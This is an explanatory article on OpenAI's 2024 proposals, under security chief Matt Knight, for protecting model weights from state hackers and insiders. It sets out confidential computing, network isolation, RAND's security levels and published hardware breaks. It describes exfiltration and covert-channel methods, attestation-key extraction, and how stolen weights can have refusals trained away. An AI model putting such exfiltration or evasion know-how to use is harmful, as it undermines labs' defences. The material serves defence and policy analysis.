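# Matt Knight on protecting frontier AI labs and model weights from advanced attackers

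## Knight's role at OpenAI and the case for protecting model weights

Matt Knight is a security engineer who joined OpenAI in 2020 and led its security program while the company grew from a small research lab into the operator of ChatGPT. He later ran its security products and resigned on 26 January 2026. During his years in charge, OpenAI began to write publicly about the risk that hackers or spies working for a government might copy the files containing a finished model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and then run the model themselves. Most software firms have little reason to fear this kind of theft. Some developers publish their models' weights, but frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, mostly keep the weights of their best models secret.

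The main public text on the subject from Knight's time as head of security is OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a blog post published on 3 May. It contains a threat model (an account of who might attack, what they want and how they could get it) and six proposed protections. OpenAI listed only itself as the author, so the post is a company statement and its wording can't safely be quoted as Knight's. However, he ran security at the time, and he is one of nine named contributors to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which came out a month later and refers back to the May post. This indirect evidence makes it very likely that he contributed to the May post too, though how much is unknown.

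### Career and titles

Knight worked on radio security before he moved to AI. The security conference HITB GSEC introduced him as a software engineer and security researcher at the firm Bastille, with an electrical engineering degree from Dartmouth College. In 2016 he exposed the internals of LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system for connected devices. Its lowest layer, which turns bits into radio waves, was closed to outsiders, so he worked out the design from the signals alone. In *Reverse Engineering the LoRa PHY*, Knight (2016) joked about internet-connected rat traps and said that security researchers relish the "new attack surfaces" of such gadgets. An attack surface is all the places where an intruder can try to get in. OpenAI used the same term eight years later to describe its own research systems.

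He then co-founded Agitator, which a National Cryptologic Foundation speaker biography described as a startup for cybersecurity and radio-frequency research. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, named an Agitator team called How Make Radio as one of ten finalists in its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. More than 30 teams had entered the three-year contest, in which radios had to share crowded frequencies without a human manager. DARPA listed teams but not their members, so the announcement is only indirect evidence about Knight.

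Accounts differ on whether Knight was OpenAI's first security hire. Storyboard18, a news site, reported that he was, and that he arrived when the lab was preparing to launch GPT-3 and an experimental API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model). A Fortune magazine headline called Ari Herbert-Voss the first, but the article itself, Goldman (2026), *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, said he joined in 2019 as the first security *research* hire. Herbert-Voss had sent hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy, who were both worried about the misuse of language models and asked him to come and study it. Both claims are probably right, since Herbert-Voss came to research what attackers could do with models like OpenAI's, and Knight came a year later to keep attackers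 out of OpenAI. This is an inference from the dates and their duties, but neither account contradicts it.

Knight's title changed during 2024, and sources disagree about what it became. He was head of security when the May 2024 post appeared, and OpenAI (2024) used that title on 28 May when it named him to its board's new Safety and Security Committee. In September, as technology chief Mira Murati left, Altman announced that Knight would be chief information security officer (CISO). The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* quoted Altman as saying that Knight had "already served in this capacity for a long time", and Business Today (2024) also presented the appointment as making the role official. Weeks later, Dane Stuckey joined from the data analytics company Palantir. Bloomberg (2024) reported that he and Knight would share the post, but SecurityWeek's *Dane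 Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* describes Stuckey as CISO and Knight as head of security again.

By mid-2025 Knight had moved to products. The programme entry for Fordham University's conference talk *The Year of AI* lists him as vice president of security products and gives both older titles as former roles. When he resigned, Storyboard18 called him "vice president and chief information security officer". He was a vice president, but the second title looks out of date, particularly since the same article credits him with leading security products in recent years, up to the launch of Aardvark, an AI tool for defending software. The May 2024 post therefore dates from when he ran OpenAI's own defences, while his statements from mid-2025 onward are those of a product executive.

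### What the weights are

A large language model runs a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes in text as numbers and predicts the next fragment of text. The weights are the factors in those multiplications, and they start out more or less random. Training software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with what came next, and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting weights are, in OpenAI's words, "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Someone with those files, suitable chips and a program that performs the multiplications in the right order can run the model.

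### The threat model of May 2024

OpenAI described the attackers as "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims". It said that it defended against them every day and expected the threat to grow as AI gained strategic importance. It named no country and described no incident, so readers in 2024 had to take this largely on trust. The labs have since acted as if they believe the threat is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the US intelligence services.

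Model weights merit particular protection because they put the result of training, which combines sophisticated algorithms, curated data and vast computing resources, in a single set of files. A thief who takes the files gets the benefit of all three without having to assemble them.

OpenAI's argument centred on the need to keep weights online, where it said they provide nearly all their usefulness to society. The company must load them onto internet-facing machines to serve customers and onto research machines to develop new models, and each set of credentials for the research machines is another that attackers could steal. Encryption offers only limited protection because the weights must be decrypted before the model can run, and whoever controls the machines and procedures that decrypt them can take them. OpenAI granted that ordinary defences such as network monitoring and access controls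 can be robust, but held that protecting weights while keeping them available would need new methods.

Although the model weights are "online," ChatGPT users only exchange text with the service and never access the weights file. To reach it, an attacker would have to get from the public side of the service to the machines behind it, or come in through an employee or a supplier. The argument is that some such path must exist and cannot be permanently closed while the service runs.

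OpenAI contrasted this with two valuable secrets that can stay offline. One is the private key of a root certificate authority, the organisation at the top of the chain of trust that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Its owner can disconnect the key from the internet permanently, lock it in specialised hardware under physical guard, and divide it among several custodians. OpenAI mentioned Shamir's Secret Sharing as a way to divide the key. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian holds one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require *k* custodians, the scheme uses a curve of degree *k* − 1 instead of a line. The other secret is the key to a cryptocurrency "cold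 wallet", which the owner also keeps offline.

These arrangements work because the owner rarely needs the secret. A root authority takes its key out of the vault to sign a few certificates for subordinate authorities, then puts it back. A lab could also split a weights file among custodians, but it would have to reassemble the pieces before the model could produce any text and keep them assembled while customers were using it. Some keys do have to work online, and small protected chips can use them to sign messages without ever releasing them. OpenAI noted that such chips are "limited in their operations". They can handle signing, which is a short calculation with a short number, but a language model has to pull a large share of its weights through powerful processors for every fragment of text.

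The contrast is fair, though limited. OpenAI could have made it stronger by adding that nobody can revoke a copied model, whereas browser makers can remove a compromised root authority from their lists.

The case for keeping weights accessible is weaker for models that are finished but not yet on sale. In the June follow-up, OpenAI called unreleased weights "paramount to protect". The first of the two reasons for access, serving customers, does not apply to them, so only researchers need to reach them. How far a lab can isolate the machines that hold them therefore depends on how much inconvenience its researchers will accept, which is a softer constraint than the one in the May post.

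### How long copying takes

Weights are harder to steal than keys in one respect, because a large model takes time to move, while a thief can photograph or memorise a key.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. These round figures are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Calculation | Time to copy |
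|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds | about 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds | about 9.3 days |

At two bytes per weight, both times double. A cap on outgoing traffic can therefore stretch the theft from an evening to more than a week, which helps if someone notices during that week. The thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so there is no missing file to alert the lab.

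Skilled attackers can stay hidden for much longer than that. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND, described the SolarWinds intrusion to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. It reached 18,000 organisations, singled out more than 200 of them for closer attention, and had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. Sending the terabyte in the example over 14 months would take only about 0.2 megabits per second, less than a video call uses, so a speed limit alone would not stop an intruder that patient. OpenAI said in June 2024 that its research network blocked all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. This is a stronger measure because a thief must first find an approved destination to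 abuse. OpenAI withheld the details of how it detects intruders, so outsiders cannot judge its detection methods.

Insiders can bypass much of this. Nevo gave the example of a company where 50 employees can read the weights and the employer is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly two chances in three of a leak. The calculation assumes the employees are independent of one another, and the 98 percent is hypothetical. Still, it lends some support to OpenAI's remark about researchers' credentials, because every person who needs the weights for work adds to the risk, however carefully the company hires.

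### What a thief would gain, and what he would still lack

The May post assumed that stolen weights are very valuable. Three months later, Nevo explained why to Rodriguez and Harris. The first reason is that a thief saves the money needed to train a model. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which exclude staff, infrastructure and everything else outside the final training run. Those figures are from 2024, for models long since superseded, and he noted at the time that costs were rising fast.

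The second gain for an attacker who steals the weights is that the lab can no longer supervise how the model is used. A lab can watch what customers ask its models and cut off those who seem to be planning harm, but it can't see how a copy on someone else's machines is used. Labs also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training.

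A thief still needs chips to run the model on, people who understand machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's architecture that the weights do not fully reveal. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. He put the price of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens. A small group that wants help with one terrible project could easily afford that. A government that hopes to run a stolen model across its whole economy needs data centres full of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models run. Without them the weights are of limited use to it, so the theft is worth most to a state that already has the chips but lags in training.

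Rodriguez raised a good objection in the interview, that the next generation of models might soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo said the answer depends on the threat. In a contest between countries, a stolen model does lose value as better ones appear, although he thought the theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. But he worried most about catastrophic misuse, and the objection doesn't apply there, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker releases a better one.

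The objection does expose a limit in the May post's focus on files. Weights contain the results of a lab's training methods but not the methods themselves, so a thief can run and adapt today's model but needs the lab's research to learn how to train its successor. In June 2024 OpenAI listed "algorithmic secrets" next to weights among the things its research systems must protect. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), staff had been warning since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Most of its code sat in a single repository, and anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights and that much of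 its most sensitive work sits elsewhere under strict access controls. Even if both statements are right, a spy who copied training methods from that repository could use them for more than one model, though he would have to pay for his own training runs.

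## The six protections OpenAI proposed in May 2024

OpenAI proposed six measures to supplement ordinary security: trusted computing for AI accelerators, network and tenant isolation, stricter data-centre security, AI-specific audits, AI for cyber defence, and redundancy backed by research. It said achieving them at the scale of advanced AI would take "research, investment, and commitment", so the list is an agenda rather than a record of what the company already had in place.

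### How confidential computing protects weights

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing restricts decryption to a protected area that administrators and the operating system cannot read. By 2024, CPUs had offered this for years, but the first GPUs with it were just reaching the market.

OpenAI listed the properties it wanted from such GPUs but no procedure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which an AI security company wrote with OpenAI's competitor, supplies the missing steps. Applied to a GPU, they run as follows:

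1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores only the encrypted files. The decryption key stays in a separate key service.
2. A GPU that is to run the model starts the approved software and signs an attestation report, which contains fingerprints of that software and a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones the lab has approved.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only that GPU has the private key needed to read it.
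5. The GPU decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

The third step requires the GPU to prove that it is genuine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how NVIDIA's H100 does this. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its own firmware (its built-in software) to derive the key that signs its reports. A verifier follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements in the report with NVIDIA's reference values. A counterfeit chip lacks the secret, and a chip with altered firmware produces measurements that don't match.

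OpenAI wanted to encrypt weights for specific GPUs, so that no other chip could decrypt them. Current products also depend on the server's CPU. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the key service releases the key to a confidential virtual machine, a protected area on the CPU, which then passes the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's GPU protection can't work without the CPU's, and that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The lab therefore has to trust two chips, usually from different makers.

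OpenAI also hoped users could encrypt their prompts all the way to the GPU. This protects customers' privacy more than it protects the weights. Apple, Google and Meta already run versions of it, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

### Who can still get the weights

Confidential computing protects model weights from two kinds of attacker. A thief who copies the stored files gets only encrypted data, though he may keep it in case he gets the key later. An intruder who takes over the host machine, or a dishonest administrator of it, can shut the model down but can't read its weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both protections, along with the threats the technology does not cover: compromised key-release administrators, vulnerable code inside the protected machine, side channels (such as information leaked through timing or power use) and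 physical attack.

The key-release staff are probably the easiest of these for a spy to exploit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone allowed to edit the rules for releasing the key can in effect decrypt the weights, so an attacker who recruits or tricks one of these people doesn't have to break any encryption. A key service that runs inside protected hardware reduces this risk but is hard to build.

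Attestation shows that a server is running the program the lab approved, but that program may still contain a bug that lets an attacker take it over. Someone who compromises the machines on which the lab builds its software could also plant a backdoor before approval, and the backdoored version would then pass every later check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that several parties can repeat and compare. They also warn labs to withdraw approval from old versions, because an attacker could otherwise start one with a known flaw and receive a real key.

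The design covers only finished models in use. If training happens outside protected hardware, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before the first of the five steps.

### What it costs in speed

OpenAI called GPU confidential computing "nascent" and said the technology needed investment in hardware and software before it could handle many large language models. Researchers have since measured how it affects performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) tested language models on H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used the newer B200 chip.

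| Study | Hardware and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, running language models | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running Mistral-7B | about 15% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 17% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, running MiniMax-M2.7 | about 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, running MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% less output |
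| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model with 41 billion weights | steps take 13% longer |

The table's percentages are the speed gap divided by normal speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the gap by the slower, protected speed.

Software explains much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates about as fast as before and that the delay comes from encrypted communication. Sending it one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Such delays cut the output of a standard setup on one GPU by 35 to 39 percent, but that of a tuned one by less than 1 percent. The loss was also smaller for longer answers, falling from about 14 percent at 256 tokens to about 1 percent at 2,048 in one series of tests on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, so their low figures call for some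 caution, though they also published the high ones.

Speed is no longer a strong objection to using confidential mode to serve customers, but its effect on training is less certain. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server with eight GPUs, whereas a frontier lab trains across many servers. They note that confidential mode blocks the usual fast route between a GPU and the network, but they did not measure how much this slows training. The hardware is still improving. When Gu and colleagues tested their H100 server, confidential mode worked with only one GPU at a time. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

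### Published breaks

OpenAI also warned that CPU versions of confidential computing had "had their share of vulnerabilities" and that GPU versions would not be flawless. The most serious break since then, TEE.fail, came through the CPU. The Hacker News (2025) reported it that October. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has physical access to a server's memory and controls its operating system. The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

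Attestation was the guarantee that failed. The researchers extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then produce valid attestation reports for computers with no protection. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads unprotected while passing every check. A key service that relied only on those reports would presumably release the key to a lab's weights to an unprotected computer.

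Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and announces no mitigation. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these protections are for.

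Schneier's objection matters more for AI labs than for most customers. OpenAI wanted to protect its weights from technicians in rented data centres, whose jobs give them physical access. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, requires the hardware that guards the most dangerous models to be protected against physical attack. The Intel and AMD chips that Chuang and colleagues attacked don't provide that protection. For now, a lab has to keep untrusted people away from the machines, and it can configure the key service to accept only particular processors in buildings the lab trusts.

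A weakness reported in July 2026 can be exploited without physical access to the server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker with a compromised machine can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server. The client checks the right server but then encrypts its data for the wrong one, because attestation identifies the software but not where it is running. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

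The evidence that the GPU itself is vulnerable is weaker. *Kraken* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of whether a GPU's electromagnetic emissions reveal a language model's weights to someone at a distance. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 leaves some information about its commands unencrypted, which could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. They could not check how the weights themselves are transferred, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. Census Labs reviewed H100 machines on Google Cloud and similarly could not independently verify some of the firmware that attestation depends on. A lab that uses the technology therefore has to rely on the chip makers' assurances for part of it.

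### Why OpenAI avoided the word "airgap"

An airgapped computer has no connection to outside networks. OpenAI accepted that separating networks is a powerful control, used for example to protect critical infrastructure. But it called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises for systems as connected as AI services. Even an isolated cluster needs people to update, monitor and repair it, and they need some way in. OpenAI said it would rather specify the result, which is that AI systems can work offline, with no way for attackers to get in or data to get out. It wanted the same for the networks administrators use to manage those systems.

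This kind of isolation protects against a remote attacker, who needs one path to send commands in and another to send the weights out. It does little against someone inside the building. OpenAI also conceded that it does not suit internet-facing tools, so it mainly helps protect unreleased models.

OpenAI was right about the term "air gap". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the routes open to attackers, so even a real air gap does not guarantee security.

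But OpenAI's replacement, "flexible network isolation", is hardly more precise, since the post doesn't specify which connections may remain or who may approve them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a much stricter design, which divides the system into separate zones and uses data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

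### What tenant isolation demands of a cloud provider

A cloud provider rents machines in the same data centre to many customers, called tenants. OpenAI asked for designs that rule out whole classes of flaws that could let an intruder in one tenant's systems reach weights in another's. *PAGE404* (2026) demonstrates information leaks even between separate partitions of a single NVIDIA GPU. A spying program in one partition could identify which of ten workloads was running in another with 94 percent accuracy. Two cooperating programs could also pass messages between partitions at 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, copying the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 30 years, but copying a 256-bit decryption key would take 0.03 seconds. The second attack needs a program already planted on the victim's side, and a lab can avoid both attacks by not sharing its GPUs.

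OpenAI also demanded that weights be out of reach of the provider's own "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", and of outsiders who steal these employees' credentials or bribe or pressure them. This is a difficult requirement because providers normally keep administrative tools that can copy or reconfigure a customer's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System as a design meant to give the provider's operators no access. They add that customers can find such a promise hard to verify, although an outside firm has reviewed Amazon's.

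### Data centres and the people in them

For the buildings, OpenAI listed fortification, access controls, round-the-clock monitoring, rules for destroying data, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and two-person rules, under which nobody may do sensitive work alone. These measures stop a burglar or a technician acting alone, but not a hacker who comes in over the network.

A two-person rule protects better when the company pairs people at random than when they can choose their partners. In Nevo's hypothetical company, 50 people have access and each has a 98 percent chance of being trustworthy. If the company pairs them at random, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. But the chance that the 50 include at least two disloyal people is about 26 percent, and if those two can arrange to work together, the rule fails.

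OpenAI also suggested research into supply-chain verification, tamper-evident systems and remote "kill switches". Supply-chain checks are meant to catch hardware altered before delivery, which guards at the data centre would not notice. A kill switch would cut off the data centre or wipe its data when someone suspects a break-in. It could interrupt a slow theft, but it can't retrieve weights already stolen, and an attacker who gained control of it could use it for sabotage.

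The insiders in these passages work for the cloud provider or in the data centre. The threat model includes OpenAI's own researchers as people whose credentials attackers might steal, but none of the six measures is specifically about them. Confidential computing alone wouldn't stop a trusted researcher who is allowed to change the approved software or the key-release rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for the most dangerous models, a lab might deny even itself direct access to the weights from the start of training. OpenAI's omission partly reflects the post's focus on infrastructure, and the June follow-up did cover researchers, with time-limited access and approval by several people, as Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported. Still, a lab that adopted only the May measures would be better protected from cloud and data-centre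 staff than from its own. Knowledge of training methods is even more exposed than the weights because, as a RAND report on algorithmic insights notes, it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### Audits, AI for defence and defence in depth

The fourth measure, AI-specific audits, also focuses outward. OpenAI wanted assurance that infrastructure providers protect a lab's intellectual property, and expected new AI standards to join general ones such as SOC 2 and those of ISO and NIST. An audit can expose a careless provider but won't stop a spy who exploits a flaw the auditors missed. Work on a dedicated standard has since begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants to define protection against the most capable states, including protection against insiders and supply-chain attacks.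 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains a first version of the standard.

One of the protections was using AI for cyber defence. OpenAI said it already used its models to analyse sensitive security records in volumes too large for human analysts. This helps more against intruders who leave traces in those records than against an employee whose theft looks like normal work. OpenAI later made AI for cyber defence part of a broader cybersecurity action plan, which calls for getting advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly.

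The last measure combines research, including attempts to defeat the other five, with defence in depth. OpenAI assumed that individual controls would fail and wanted the rest to hold when they did. That works only if the controls fail independently. If two independent controls each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if both rely on the same secret, a thief who has it gets past both every time. In TEE.fail, the GPU's protection depended on the CPU's, so one stolen key was enough to get around both.

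## Reactions and Knight's own statements, May to October 2024

OpenAI's May post drew little public debate. Trade sites mostly summarised it, as Maginative did in *OpenAI Calls for Evolution in AI Infrastructure Security*. The Decoder also guessed, in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, that the six measures hinted at how the company would protect GPT-5, which it had not yet released.

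Geeky Gadgets, a consumer technology site, read the post as part of a move away from open models and contrasted it with Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone could download. It also warned that models might run only on specific hardware, which would centralise control over AI. But the post didn't change who could download OpenAI's models, because the company already sold access to GPT-3 and GPT-4 while keeping their weights secret. The hardware concern deserves more attention, and another critic put it more sharply.

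### The objection to locked GPUs

Matthew Berman, who makes YouTube videos about AI, called the plan "highly concerning". In his video description, which appears on Video Highlight's *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs?!*, he objected that only "authorized" parties would be able to train and run models. According to the site's machine-written summary, he feared that GPUs might need approval before they could run a given model, which would make it harder for small companies to enter the market. He suspected that common security standards could have the same effect and might lead to regulatory capture, where the largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He also argued that security matters less when weights are open, since everyone already has them.

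Berman was reacting to OpenAI's statement that the technology, once fully developed, could make weights "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties". OpenAI didn't specify who would do the authorising. But the statement concerns weights that someone has chosen to encrypt, and OpenAI introduced the subject by saying that developers "may wish to protect these files". The natural reading is that each developer decides which chips may decrypt its own models. A GPU with this feature can still run unencrypted weights, so Llama 3 would work on it without anyone's permission. Locking people out of other companies' models would require chips that run only weights with an approved signature. OpenAI did not propose such chips or suggest restricting who may train a model.

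The objection is stronger as a warning about what governments or chip makers might do later. Attestation relies on the chip maker's certificates, which gives that company some say over whose hardware counts as trustworthy. OpenAI also expected new "security and regulatory standards" for AI. If a government required attested GPUs and expensive audits to run advanced models, small firms would find it hardest to comply. That is a reason to watch how regulators use the technology, but a weak argument against a lab encrypting its own files. Few others seem to have discussed the question publicly.

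### Knight's podcast appearances

Knight appeared on two podcasts around this time. One was *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz posted three days after OpenAI's proposals. He joined Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, the security chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The firm listed misuse of language models by nation-state attackers among the topics. Misuse differs from theft because a government can misuse a model through an ordinary account.

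Knight made his clearest personal statement on the May proposals on 4 June in *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), the podcast of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). He thought GPU confidential computing could become "a pretty important layer for protecting AI services", and he invited researchers to seek funding for work on it from OpenAI's cybersecurity grant programme, which offered $1 million in cash as well as free use of OpenAI's models. The May post carries only the company's name, so this remark is evidence that Knight personally supported the first measure it proposed. He was as cautious as the company had been, describing the technology as one layer of protection that "could be" important.

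Knight also explained why he wanted to use AI for defence, the fifth measure. He argued that every security team lacks expertise and needs to work faster and cover more ground, because there is always more code and more logs to analyse. Language models could ease those constraints, but he called them "very imperfect on their own" and said his team looked for uses where it could manage their faults. The interview was about software security in general and did not cover spies or stolen weights.

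### What OpenAI already had in place

On 5 June, a day after that podcast, OpenAI published the follow-up post that names Knight among its contributors. It described controls already in use to secure the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, whereas the May post had mostly set out what the company wanted the industry to develop.

A researcher who needed to open the storage that held a model's weights first had to log in through Microsoft's identity service, which looks for unusual logins and can ask for more proof when a session seems risky. He then requested access through AccessManager, an OpenAI-built tool that sent each request to the approvers named in its policies. More than one person had to approve access to weights, and the permission expired after a set time unless he renewed it. People made the decisions, but OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the tool to suggest roles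 that would give users access to what they were looking for, so that staff would not use broad roles with more access than they needed.

Similarly, several people had to approve any change to the software that ran the machines before it went live, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, to plant a backdoor. OpenAI kept the list of approved destinations for outgoing traffic short by reaching cloud services over private connections instead of the internet. It ran some riskier tasks inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. An outside consultancy tested the research environment, as did OpenAI's own red team, staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses.

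Maginative praised the "thoughtfully designed, multi-layered" approach, and in principle it addresses the stolen researcher credentials that had worried OpenAI in May. There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI said that research sometimes made it vital to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but it didn't say how common these exceptions were, and a patient attacker would look for them. The research systems also ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI did not explain how it kept Microsoft's engineers away from the weights, although it had asked cloud providers for that protection a month earlier. OpenAI did not list confidential computing among the June controls.

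### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) published a more demanding standard within weeks of the May post. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the report, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and thanked Clinton and Bolina by name but not Knight. Some of the experts chose to remain anonymous.

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal weights and, with the experts' help, estimates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class of attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table gives examples for the first four levels and compares them with OpenAI's June account.

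| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Described by OpenAI in June 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Staff get only the access they need | Yes |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encryption keys in a key management system; outside security reviews | Key management for sensitive data; an outside test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies | Approval by several people; interfaces that make weights hard to copy | Approval by several people only |
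| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the speed of outgoing data | Neither |

OpenAI gave only high-level details and may have had controls it didn't mention, so the comparison isn't enough to assign the company a level. It does suggest that the controls OpenAI described were closer to protection against criminals and insiders than against a determined government.

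SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND had in mind an attack with a budget of up to $1 billion, backed by tools and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. According to a summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development, and governments will probably have to help. RAND's experts disagreed more about the capabilities of states than about those of criminals, so the standards are least certain for the highest security levels.

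RAND and OpenAI agreed on much of the problem. Both focused on weights for much the same reason and accepted that a model serving customers online is hard to isolate. RAND listed confidential computing at SL4 with the note "when available", which fits OpenAI's description of the technology as immature. RAND also required two independent layers of security from SL3 upward, much like OpenAI's defence in depth.

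RAND's recommendations and the May post differed most on insider threats. RAND called these one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, and its list of attacks included bribing staff, extorting them and getting a spy hired. The May post had no measure aimed at a lab's own researchers. RAND wanted labs to give fewer people access to the weights, and to make those who kept access work through software that lets them use the weights but not freely copy them.

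This last idea also weakens OpenAI's argument that weights are exposed because they must be online. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require reading the whole weight file. A researcher who needs to run or adjust a model can often do so through a narrow interface that does not expose the file. A lab can therefore restrict access to the weights much more than it restricts use of the model.

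*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, gives the most recent estimate. It places frontier companies broadly at SL3, the middle of RAND's scale, which is not designed to stop nation-state attackers. The earlier forum post put most labs at SL2 or SL3. Both are rough estimates by outsiders. The essay also says Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing bandwidth, though through the network instead of the hardware. It reports some signs that OpenAI may be doing the same, but fewer details are public.

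### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In July 2024 The New York Times reported a break-in that OpenAI had not made public. The story, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, relied on two unnamed people who knew about the incident. Early in 2023 a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models.

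Executives told staff about the incident at a meeting in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting alone and had no links to another country's government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

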